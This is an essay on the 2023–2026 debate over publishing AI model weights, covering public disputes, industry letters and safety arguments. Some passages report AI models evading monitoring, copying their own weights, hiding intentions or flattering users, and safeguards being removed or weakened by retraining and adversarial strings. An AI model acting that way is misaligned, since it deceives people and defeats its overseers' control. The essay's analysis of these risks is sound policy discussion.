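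LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. By autumn 2023 they disagreed publicly about the dangers of AI. Hinton had left Google that spring and was warning that AI might take over. Bengio had signed the letter calling for a pause. In October LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, urged researchers who doubted the extinction scenarios and favoured open-source AI to speak up.

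Bengio answered LeCun on Facebook. He wrote that he had long supported open source but that future systems would be more dangerous in the wrong hands. Giving them to everyone so that good people could balance bad ones reminded him of the libertarian case for letting everybody own a machine gun. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people build guns to kill but build AI to make humans more intelligent.

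On 24 October 2023 Bengio, Hinton and some twenty colleagues published a short paper, "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress". They wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future models and to require security that could keep out a hostile state's hackers. A developer under that security requirement could hardly publish its model's weights. Five days later LeCun wrote on Twitter that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying for rules that would suit their companies, and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He warned that if the lobbying succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI.

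Hinton replied to a similar charge from Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the AI research group Google Brain, who had suggested that big companies were promoting the fear of extinction for their own benefit. Hinton pointed out that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. This answered doubts about his motives but not LeCun's complaint, which was about the consequences of the warnings. An honest warning can still help a large company, and LeCun's prediction about monopoly could be correct even if the warnings were true. Hinton also mocked the case for openness: "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer".

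On 31 October, the day before the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, Mozilla published a "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness". LeCun and Ng were among more than seventy initial signatories. The signatories acknowledged that criminals could abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers could deploy them badly, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control was the only way to protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also feared that governments would rush into rules that concentrated power.

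The statement combined the arguments about risk and power, and many people could sign it because it was cautious about both. Hardly anyone claimed that proprietary control was the only protection. Bengio had the narrower concern that some future model might be so dangerous that its weights should stay private. The signatories didn't say whether such a model could exist or what its developer should do. They asked for a range of approaches "from open source to open science", which would leave room for a company that let outsiders study its model without giving them the weights.

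### Connor Leahy against Guillaume Verdon

Leahy's second debate, in February 2024, was with Verdon, the founder of e/acc. The three-hour programme began with the question of whether society should ban any technology at all, according to the running order in MLStreetTalk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024).

If Verdon said no, he would have to defend a right to build doomsday machines, and if he said yes, the two would be arguing about where to draw a line. According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, notes by a viewer who leaned towards e/acc in practice, Verdon avoided a direct answer for much of the first hour, then allowed that banning some technologies might be right. The concession doesn't show that model weights should be banned, but it does mean that a general objection to control can't settle the question, and that someone has to look at what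 a particular model can do.

The debaters then discussed open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet and whether technology favours attack or defence. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, a long commentary by a blogger whose views are closer to Leahy's, found the two men's views of the world remarkably similar. It criticised Verdon for repeatedly moving between modest claims, such as the need to avoid excessive central control, and much stronger ones about growth.

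The commentary also covers Leahy's argument that a society has to limit competition and that the state ultimately enforces those limits through its monopoly on violence. Verdon objected mildly at the time but later, on Twitter, treated the remark as a call for violence. That was unfair to Leahy, who was describing how any law works. But the underlying worry, which Hotz had also expressed, was genuine. To keep weights secret, a government must be willing to punish people for copying files. Leahy considered this a normal part of keeping civil peace, while Verdon thought no one should have such power over AI.

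### Vinod Khosla against Marc Andreessen

The investors Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla began quarrelling after Elon Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024. Musk, who had co-founded the company, sued partly because it no longer published its work. Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended it on Twitter. Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open source, according to *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024). Khosla replied, "would you open source the manhattan project?" He said AI mattered even more to national security because the United States was in a technological and economic war with China that it had to win.

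Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, a laboratory would need strict vetting of its staff, constant internal surveillance, and hardened buildings with armed guards day and night. OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese", he wrote. A spy could bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops, and he assumed that China was already downloading the American laboratories' research and code every night. He concluded that the government must nationalize OpenAI at once. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) explains that he didn't want this. He was trying to show where Khosla's premise led, and a follow-up post called every part of the scenario absurd. "AI isn't nukes, it's math", he wrote, and companies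 of every size and open-source developers should be free to work on it.

The argument works against anyone who calls AI a weapon to keep competitors out but protects it like an ordinary business secret. It has little force against Khosla, because he accepted part of its conclusion. Bad security is a reason for better security, and he agreed that the government should help protect the leading laboratories and require them to accept that protection.

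Khosla feared China. If China really had the laboratories' work already, secrecy would deny it nothing, as Zuckerberg also argued that July. This argument for publishing is weaker for someone who fears terrorists or reckless hobbyists, because a government that steals weights will probably keep them to itself.

Andreessen offered no evidence for the nightly downloads. Two cases made public soon afterwards showed weak security but nothing on that scale, and neither involved stolen weights. On 6 March the US Justice Department announced charges against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing secrets about AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies. In July The New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023, and that the company believed he had no link to a foreign government.

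The history of the Manhattan Project supports both sides. The project had guards and vetted its staff, but Soviet spies still got in. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Secrecy failed against the most determined rival, but it may have delayed the Soviet bomb.

Khosla, though easily mistaken for a safety advocate in this exchange, said that development should not slow down, because enemy states were a far greater danger. He and Andreessen both wanted fast progress but disagreed about who should receive the results. Khosla was not hostile to openness in general, and Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI’s climate impact*, credits him with pioneering open-source software at Sun Microsystems. But he thought the stakes changed as the technology improved. In *Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI seems like a salve*,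 an article about his posts of 6 March, he agrees with an old email in which Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told Musk the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

Andreessen saw the national interest differently. In 2024 he told the economist Tyler Cowen why he thought open source was important for national security (*Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism*, Conversations with Tyler). Andreessen and his opponent both had money at stake. Andreessen's firm had led an investment in Mistral AI, the French developer of open-weight models, three months before the quarrel.

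LeCun joined in, writing that nobody was asking governments to ban closed AI, but some people were lobbying them to ban or limit open AI, either for military and economic reasons or because of what he called "the fantasy of existential risk". He was right about the lobbying, which grew louder that summer over California's safety bill SB 1047. But that doesn't mean the lobbyists were wrong, because a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later.

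The two investors briefly found common ground when Khosla asked who would decide the values that AI models follow. Andreessen's answer was "crazed activist lunatics" at a few West Coast technology companies. In his view, closed models were dangerous because of who ran them, and better safety tests would not have met that objection. Khosla kept using his comparison, and explained it again in a December 2024 interview, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024). He was still describing a "techno-economic war" in March 2026, according to *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026).

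### How well the analogies fit weights

In all these exchanges, the speakers compared model weights to other things, and each chose a comparison that made his conclusion look obvious. Those things differ in ways that matter for control.

| | Cost of one more copy | Scarce materials | Can the maker fix a flaw later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Enormous | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Only the state that owns it can |
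| Gun | Moderate | None | By recall, if owners return it |
| Book | Small | None | In a new edition; old copies remain |
| Open-source software | Almost nothing | None | Yes, for everyone who installs the update |
| Open weights | Almost nothing | None to copy; costly chips to run the largest | In a new version; old copies remain |

**Nuclear weapons.** Khosla and Hinton were right that some technologies are too dangerous for everyone to have and that nobody can take back a secret. But the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists to design a bomb without access to secrets, and they produced a credible design from published sources. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by monitoring uranium and plutonium, which are hard to make and possible to track. Someone who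 downloads a model's weights already has the expensive part and can copy it for free, so in this respect open models are harder to control than the comparison suggests. The closest equivalent to uranium is advanced chips, which is why Yudkowsky talked about them, but a model that runs on two desktop computers leaves little to track.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also overstates the danger. A bomb, as Hotz said, does nothing but blow up, while people use the same AI model to translate letters and debug programs. Banning bombs gives up no such benefits. No model in 2024 could do anything like the damage of a nuclear weapon, and Khosla was assuming that a future one could.

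Andreessen's reply that AI is "math" is true of the weights but doesn't address what they can do. Encryption is also math, and the United States restricted its export as a munition until the 1990s, then largely gave up. Few people now regret the change. That is a good precedent for openness, but encryption mostly helps people defend themselves, and Hotz conceded that nobody knew whether AI would too.

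As a comparison for model weights, the F-16 falls between a bomb and a file. Its blueprint is easy to copy, but a country that has the blueprint still needs factories, engines and trained pilots. Published weights are more like the finished aircraft, since a user can run them the same day.

The Joint Statement's claim about scrutiny rests on a comparison with open-source software. Open model weights are just as easy to copy, but whether the comparison holds for fixing flaws depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a hospital runs an open-weight model and outsiders find a trick that makes it leak patients' records, the hospital will want the corrected version, as it would with a web browser. If the flaw is that the model will help write a computer virus, the person who wants the virus has no reason to install the correction. Software maintainers rarely face this problem, because attackers normally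 exploit flaws in other people's copies, while someone who misuses a model does so on their own copy.

LeCun prefers to compare AI with the printing press. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024, he likened restrictions on AI to the Ottoman Empire's long resistance to printing, which he blamed partly on calligraphers who wanted to keep their trade. This is a strong argument about power, because rulers and guilds have often called a new medium dangerous when it threatened them. Books are also an obvious baseline for marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people can already do without it.

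But unlike a textbook, a model can answer a confused user's next question, find the mistake and, if connected to other software, carry out some of the work. Before release, a developer can only sample what a model will do, whereas a publisher can read a whole book before printing it. Other people may also add abilities to the model after its release.

Bengio's gun comparison is the closest to the claim that good people with AI will stop bad people with AI. It is unfair to that claim in one way, because a gun protects its owner mostly by threatening someone else, whereas the assistant Hotz wanted would filter messages and repair software without hurting anyone. The comparison also makes open-weight models look easier to control than they are. A state can number guns, check buyers and confiscate weapons from people who misuse them, but it can do none of this with a file that anyone can copy.

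LeCun answered that people make guns to kill and AI to help. But governments also regulate things made for good purposes, including mining explosives and many medicines, when enough people misuse them. The gun comparison fits people like Hotz better than either scientist suggested. Some Americans defend private gun ownership as a check on government, even though they know that guns also kill innocent people. Statistics on shootings seldom change their minds, and Hotz's answer about the kitchen device suggests that figures on the misuse of open models would not have changed his.

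## The case that open release makes AI safer

Many defenders of open weights think people would be in greater danger if developers kept the weights to themselves.

Marc Andreessen made an early version of the claim that open release makes AI safer in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), published in June, three months after LLaMA leaked. He conceded that criminals would use AI and argued that the answer was to use it against them. A month later Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches people to train neural networks, wrote a more careful version. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he warned that secrecy would leave the most powerful technology to large companies and thieves. In July 2026 a coalition of companies made the claim to American policymakers in an open letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the letter's text and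 signatories.

None of them laid out the whole argument step by step. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Attackers will obtain capable models anyway. Andreessen thought the knowledge had already spread too far to contain, and Howard thought people would steal or rebuild whatever companies withheld.
2. Defenders need models as good as the attackers'. The signatories of the letter hold this about computer security, and Andreessen held it about crime and terrorism in general.
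3. Many people examining a model will find flaws that its developer missed. Andreessen, Howard and the signatories all take this from the history of open-source software.
4. If a few companies hold all the strong models, one theft or failure can hurt everybody. Howard and the signatories both argue this.

If all four claims are true, publishing a model's weights adds little to what attackers can do and a lot to what defenders can do. Evidence could disprove any of them. How far each one is true also matters. For example, if attackers would otherwise wait two years for an equally capable model, publication saves them those two years.

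### Whether attackers will have the models anyway

In his essay, Andreessen considered five fears about AI and rejected four. He thought AI was no more likely than a toaster to come alive and want to kill people. He accepted the fifth fear, that AI would make it easier for bad people to do bad things, but thought a ban was hopeless. Plutonium is hard to get, he wrote, whereas AI is "math and code", and anyone can learn to build it from free courses and published papers. He argued that enforcing a ban might require a world government to monitor every computer, which would destroy the society the ban was meant to protect.

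This argument is convincing about the general knowledge of how to build AI, but less so about the strongest models, because someone who knows the method still needs the money and the chips. Andreessen also pointed to the open-source versions that were appearing every day, but people could get those only because developers had published them. A developer may reasonably think that a rival will soon release something just as good. But if every developer thinks so, they can use each release to justify the next. A government can stop this cycle among developers in its own country, but not among those abroad.

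Howard reviewed "Frontier AI Regulation", a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. He argues that such a model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that a pen will never be used to write a blackmail note. He concludes that a regulator who insists on a guarantee for AI must keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service such as ChatGPT.

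Anyone with the full model then has an enormous advantage, so everyone who wants power or money will try to get it. Some will bribe or blackmail employees for a copy, and others will train their own. Howard put the cost of training GPT-4 at perhaps $100 million, which most governments and any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. He expected a world of "haves" and "have-nots", with organized crime among the haves and law-abiding people as the have-nots.

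A government can steal a model or train its own, but a lone poisoner can do neither and gets one only if somebody else's stolen copy spreads. Howard assumed that stolen copies would spread through hidden websites. That prediction could fail if companies learned to guard their weights, or if thieves kept the stolen models to themselves. The first premise is close to certain if it means only that some attackers will eventually have strong models. But the argument works only if most of the attackers who matter get models about as good, and about as soon, as they would if developers published them.

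Howard also disliked the white paper's use of the nuclear term "proliferation". He pointed out that when people copy software, they call it installing or sharing. Andreessen used the word approvingly, calling the "development and proliferation of AI" a moral obligation.

### Whether defenders need the weights

Andreessen offered two remedies for misuse. The first was to enforce existing laws, since he knew of no harmful use of AI that wasn't already a crime. The second was to use AI for defence, because the capabilities that help people misuse it also help those whose job is to stop them. To counter fake videos, for example, he wanted systems that let people prove a recording is real with cryptographic signatures.

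He took this further in January 2024 in an interview with Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler. For every threat from AI, he said, somebody has to build a corresponding defence. If companies use AI to design more drugs, regulators should use it to evaluate them, and if armies have AI drones, their enemies need AI defences against drones. He raised the objection that this is an arms race which may leave nobody better off, but argued that most of these defences are worth having anyway. On this view, a system that stops AI-driven cyberattacks also improves protection against ordinary ones.

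But a defender can use good AI without having the weights. In the 2023 essay, Andreessen's defenders were governments working with private companies, and they could have bought access to closed models. He supported open-source AI there for other reasons, saying that it would be a boon to students everywhere and that people could use it however little money they had. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who wrote sceptical notes on a copy of the essay, asked who would build the defences. He suspected that Andreessen wanted government as a customer but not as a regulator. That is a fair description, but the two positions are consistent.

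The 2026 letter comes closer to giving a reason for publishing weights. Its signatories argue that defenders need comparable models to "detect, simulate, and respond to" attacks. Simulating an attack requires a model to behave like an attacker, which closed models' safeguards are designed to prevent. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Hugging Face ran into this problem the same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, whose safeguards could not distinguish its defensive work from an attack. It then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Running the model in-house also kept the details of the break-in private.

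A closed developer could avoid this problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. This would work well for a large bank, but less well for the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software the bank depends on, because someone would first have to know he exists and decide to trust him. The case for open weights is strongest for defenders like him, whom vetting programmes would miss. However, he might not use the model in time, and attackers might gain more from it than he would.

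The signatories apply the premise only to cybersecurity and never mention biological weapons. Howard did discuss them, and suggested that society protect the equipment an attacker would need, such as a benchtop machine that prints DNA. He argued that AI could help find it: "if AI can't identify it, then it can't use it." He is probably right about finding the weak points, but fixing them is slower, as he admitted. He thought securing every such machine would be a big job, though smaller than restricting the world's computers.

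### The two schools of computer security

Cowen had asked Andreessen why open-source AI was important for national security. Andreessen answered that one school of computer security held that companies should hide their source code, the instructions that programmers write, so that attackers couldn't look for mistakes in it. But hiding the code doesn't remove the mistakes, and anyone who gets hold of it has, in his words, "a complete index of all the problems". He thought code was easy to steal, and gave the same example of bribed cleaners that he used against Vinod Khosla five weeks later.

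The other school of software security publishes the code and writes it to stay secure even when attackers have read it. More people then look for mistakes. Specialists call relying on secrecy "security through obscurity", usually as an insult, and Andreessen said the field had learned over thirty or forty years that it was a bad approach. Howard made the same point in his essay, and the signatories of the letter also relied on this argument.

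For software, the second school has mostly won. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a backdoor that somebody had planted a few weeks earlier in xz, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. Because the software was open, an outsider could find the cause without special permission.

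But publishing code doesn't ensure that anyone examines it. From 2012 to 2014, OpenSSL, a program that much of the web used for encryption, contained a mistake known as Heartbleed. A visitor's computer could send a server a short message, claim that it was a long one, and get back whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords. Anyone could have read the faulty code, but few people were paid to, and nobody reported the mistake until 2014. The third premise can fail in the same way for AI models if thousands of people download them but hardly any study them.

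Weights are also harder to check than code because they contain no lines for anyone to audit, as Gary Marcus objected, and this is where the software analogy is weakest. Programmers corrected Heartbleed by making the program check the length of the message, and a reader can understand the mistake and see that the new lines fix it. With a model, developers let a machine build "a giant matrix of numbers", as Andreessen himself told Cowen a few minutes before he praised open code.

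Outsiders can still learn more from weights than from a closed service. They can run a model as often as they like, retrain it, and record its activations, the patterns of numbers inside it as it works. Howard listed these among the advantages of full access. Such methods sometimes show roughly how a model reaches an answer. But if Freund had noticed something odd in a model's answers, he probably could not have traced it to one cause. He could have retrained the model until the oddity disappeared, but he would not have known whether he had removed the cause or hidden it, or what else he had changed. Open weights therefore let many outsiders test a model, but they can't read it nearly as well as they can read source code.

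The second school also depends on a secret that Andreessen did not mention. In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Open-source encryption follows this principle, with a public method and a secret key for each user. A developer that publishes a model's weights keeps no comparable secret, because the model's safeguards are in the same file as everything else, and the people they are meant to restrain have that file.

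Howard acknowledged that even if a developer trained an open model in exactly the same way as a closed one that regulators had approved, it could never offer the same safety guarantees, because anybody could retrain it for any purpose. He called open source "not a silver bullet", but argued that society as a whole would be safer with open models, even though each model would be easier to misuse.

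### Whether few providers mean more danger

Howard thought that licensing would turn a few AI companies into single points of failure, parts whose breakdown stops the whole system. He quoted researchers at Stanford and Princeton who had warned the US government that restricting who could create models would reduce the diversity of models. He also cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on the danger of a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same few models and so shares their weaknesses. The signatories of the letter add that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

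Almost by definition, fewer providers mean fewer places where something can go wrong, but more depends on each. Whether this makes the world more dangerous depends on what goes wrong. Open weights clearly help if a provider shuts down or changes its model, because a hospital with its own copy can keep working. They also help if a provider slips its own opinions into the answers, because people can switch to another model.

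Open release helps less obviously with theft. The worst possible result of a theft is that everyone gets the weights, and publishing them does this deliberately. Howard would answer that after a theft only the wrong people have the model, which is worse than everyone having it. He is right if ordinary people could use the model to protect themselves from the thieves, so this part of the fourth premise depends on the second.

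With misuse, concentration may even be an advantage, because a single provider can notice a criminal and close his account.

Openness doesn't guarantee diversity either. Thousands of products can be built on one popular open model and inherit its flaws, much as many websites shared the Heartbleed bug. Separately owned models can also have weaknesses in common. The gibberish strings that researchers found in 2023 using a descendant of LLaMA also worked on some closed chatbots. Testing the fourth premise would require finding out whether models fail independently, not just counting the companies that make them.

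### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia and Microsoft led the campaign behind the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", published on 24 July 2026. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that it came a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot said rivalled the best of OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. Two days before the letter was published, more than 200 start-ups had written to the government to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express. China and Moonshot don't appear in the Nvidia and Microsoft letter. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on X. He said that open models strengthened safety, but also that the world needed the best open and closed models.

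Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) first appeared with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and the French company Mistral. Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI signed almost at once, and Xinhua counted 32 signatories the next day. Elon Musk gave the letter his "full support" on the first day, although his company SpaceX signed only later. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly answered the argument.

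The number of signatories shows how much of the technology industry wants open weights, but it is poor evidence that they are safe. Nvidia sells more chips when more organizations run their own models, as Shepard points out, and many of the start-ups build their products on models they would otherwise have to pay for. The signatures of security companies such as CrowdStrike, which signed at the start, and Palo Alto Networks are better evidence because defending computers is their business, though they also have customers to consider.

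Only two of the letter's ten paragraphs concern safety, and the others are mostly about competition, cost and American leadership. The first of the two contains the second premise, that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and part of the third, that many teams can find and repair weaknesses. The other adds the fourth premise and cites open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. The signatories are cautious there, writing that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that safety "may depend" on letting more people test the models. They don't use Howard's premise that attackers will get the models anyway. They write only that attackers already use advanced AI. That claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open how much a new release would add to what attackers can already do.

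Unlike Andreessen's essay, they also concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still conclude that prohibition is the wrong response, because defenders need the models. In effect, they judge that the benefit to defenders outweighs the remaining risk, but the letter gives no figures to support this.

The concession is also hard to reconcile with the signatories' later request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Like Zuckerberg's plan to change course if harmful cases appear, such a rule comes too late for weights already published. The letter could have addressed this by naming a capability that should keep a model's weights private, but it doesn't, although Meta, one of the original 25 signatories, includes such thresholds in its own framework.

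## The case that open release is irreversible proliferation

Because rules that wait for harm come too late for published weights, many safety advocates want developers to weigh the danger before release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued this more carefully than the protesters outside Meta did that year. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and by "open-source" they meant any model whose weights and design are public. Their argument has five premises:

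1. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. It cannot see what people do with their copies.
3. Its safeguards do not bind anyone who holds the weights.
4. If somebody later finds a dangerous capability in the model, or adds one, the developer cannot recall it.
5. For some kinds of harm, a single malicious person with the model may be enough.

It follows that when a model might have such a capability, its developer should keep the weights private until there is good reason to think publishing them is safe. Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially". They had in mind models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental work, and harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They did not claim that any model of 2023 was that dangerous. They expected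 some models to become safe to publish as defences improved, so they argued for delay more than for permanent secrecy.

Hardly anyone disputes the first three premises. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* notes that supporters of open weights even count the developer's loss of control as an advantage, because no single company can then decide who uses a model or how. The dispute is over the last two premises and an unstated assumption that dangerous people won't get an equally good model from somebody else.

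### What a developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI also released in 2025 and that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the copies people had already downloaded. The paper, whose co-authors include Seger, Bengio and a researcher at Hugging Face, also credits open weights with making more independent safety research possible.

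Image generators have already caused harm of this kind. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with a filter against unsafe images that users could remove by deleting one line of code, according to Seger and colleagues. The company removed inappropriate images from the training data for later versions, but users could keep the first version. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a research review for governments, found that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

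People with no criminal intent may also have reasons to refuse a safety update. Seger and colleagues note that someone who makes nude art may keep an older image generator because the update would remove that ability. People can also weaken a model's safeguards accidentally. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining.

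### Capabilities that appear after release

Seger and colleagues note that people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of a model many months after its release by writing better prompts or connecting it to other software. In the ChemCrow project, chemists gave a language model 17 specialist tools that enabled it to help design drugs and materials. ChemCrow's makers warned that it also lowered the barrier for people without training in chemistry.

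A stronger example came from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that the model was probably better at hacking than any other open-weight model at the time, but significantly worse than the strongest closed American models. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By the company's own figures, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the additional training a developer gives a model after it has learned from its main body of text.

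The June assessment was therefore accurate about GLM-5.2 but a poor guide to what the same model could do after two more months of training. The case shows that testing before release can't establish the most a model will ever be able to do. It doesn't show that anyone could have made the same improvement, since Z.ai had staff, money and chips that a lone hacker lacks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a different safety margin for open weights for a related reason, which is that developers can no longer take most of the measures that would otherwise be available to them later.

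### Whether one person is enough

Zuckerberg expected governments and large institutions to hold criminals in check because they could run many more copies of a model. Seger and colleagues doubted that the number of copies would always matter. An attacker looking for a single critical flaw in a power grid's software may need to ask only a few questions. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Llama 2 cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour.

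Safety advocates worry about how many people can obtain an open model. If a million people hold a model and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being someone who would use it for mass killing, the chance that at least one of them would is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. A closed provider with a million customers faces the same odds, but it has some chance of detecting that person.

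However, the premise holds only if the model gives someone who wants to kill many people an ability they lacked. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander observes that the median bioterrorist incident on Wikipedia's list, excluding attacks by states, killed no one. A model that only explained a textbook more clearly would still leave most would-be poisoners failing, but one that could guide a beginner through every practical step might not.

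### Misuse and loss of control

Seger and colleagues wrote mainly about misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Some safety advocates worry more about loss of control, in which the model pursues aims that nobody intended. Even if a developer aligned a powerful model so that it reliably served people and accepted correction, anyone could train the alignment out if the weights were public, and the developer could not restore it or switch the model off. Alexander calls an open-weight model "impossible to permanently align" against either danger.

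Loss of control doesn't require malicious intent, since somebody might retrain a model to act more independently to make it more useful. Seger and colleagues mention models that evade monitoring, acquire money and computing power without permission, or copy their own weights elsewhere, though they consider these risks more speculative than the risk of models helping people with weapons.

This version of the argument is weaker for now because, as Leahy told Hotz, nobody knows how to align a very powerful system. Releasing a model's weights can't remove safety that its developer never achieved. Alexander argues that even if the big companies succeeded, their aligned systems would have about six months to warn people and prepare, because the best closed models are that far ahead of the best open-weight ones. That is reassuring only if the gap lasts and the companies use the time that way. A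 company can also still shut down a closed model that misbehaves, provided it notices in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

Alexander would act early against an AI takeover but not against misuse of open weights, because he expects misuse to give more warning. He thinks a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, while criminals would cause a smaller disaster first, and the government would then ban open weights. He reasons that AI will make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that an anthrax mailing with two victims would be enough to alarm the authorities.

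However, a ban after the first attack would not remove the models already on people's computers. The plan still works if those models are only a little more dangerous than the one that caused the alarm. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no attempted attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. He thinks it more likely that attacks would become more frequent as they became deadlier, or that hacking would raise the alarm first.

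### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

Three days after the industry letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. American officials were reportedly considering whether to stop US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since users pay only for the computing power to run them.

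He then described two "nightmare scenarios". In the one that worries him most, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks China's Communist Party is the most capable threat of this kind, though not the only one. He wrote that it does not matter whether such a model has open weights, and that the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the Chinese army and security services.

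His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models may have serious alignment problems. He argued that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because it is very hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights once they are released. He added that it does not matter whether a model comes from China, and that banning American businesses from using such models would not help because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

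Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- **Chips.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling. He thinks this is the most direct way to prevent the first scenario, and that it would also limit the training of dangerous models beyond the reach of American law.
- **Distillation.** Governments should stop companies from training models on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers within months of the American frontier, but not past it.
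- **Testing.** Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

The first two measures would also hamper Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the statement was unlikely to satisfy people who doubted his motives. But the testing rule would also bind Anthropic, and he rejected the ban that would have helped the company most. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that export controls can work even though developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

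Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, accepting that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disagreed with what he took to be two of its claims, that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he feared that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case, such as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

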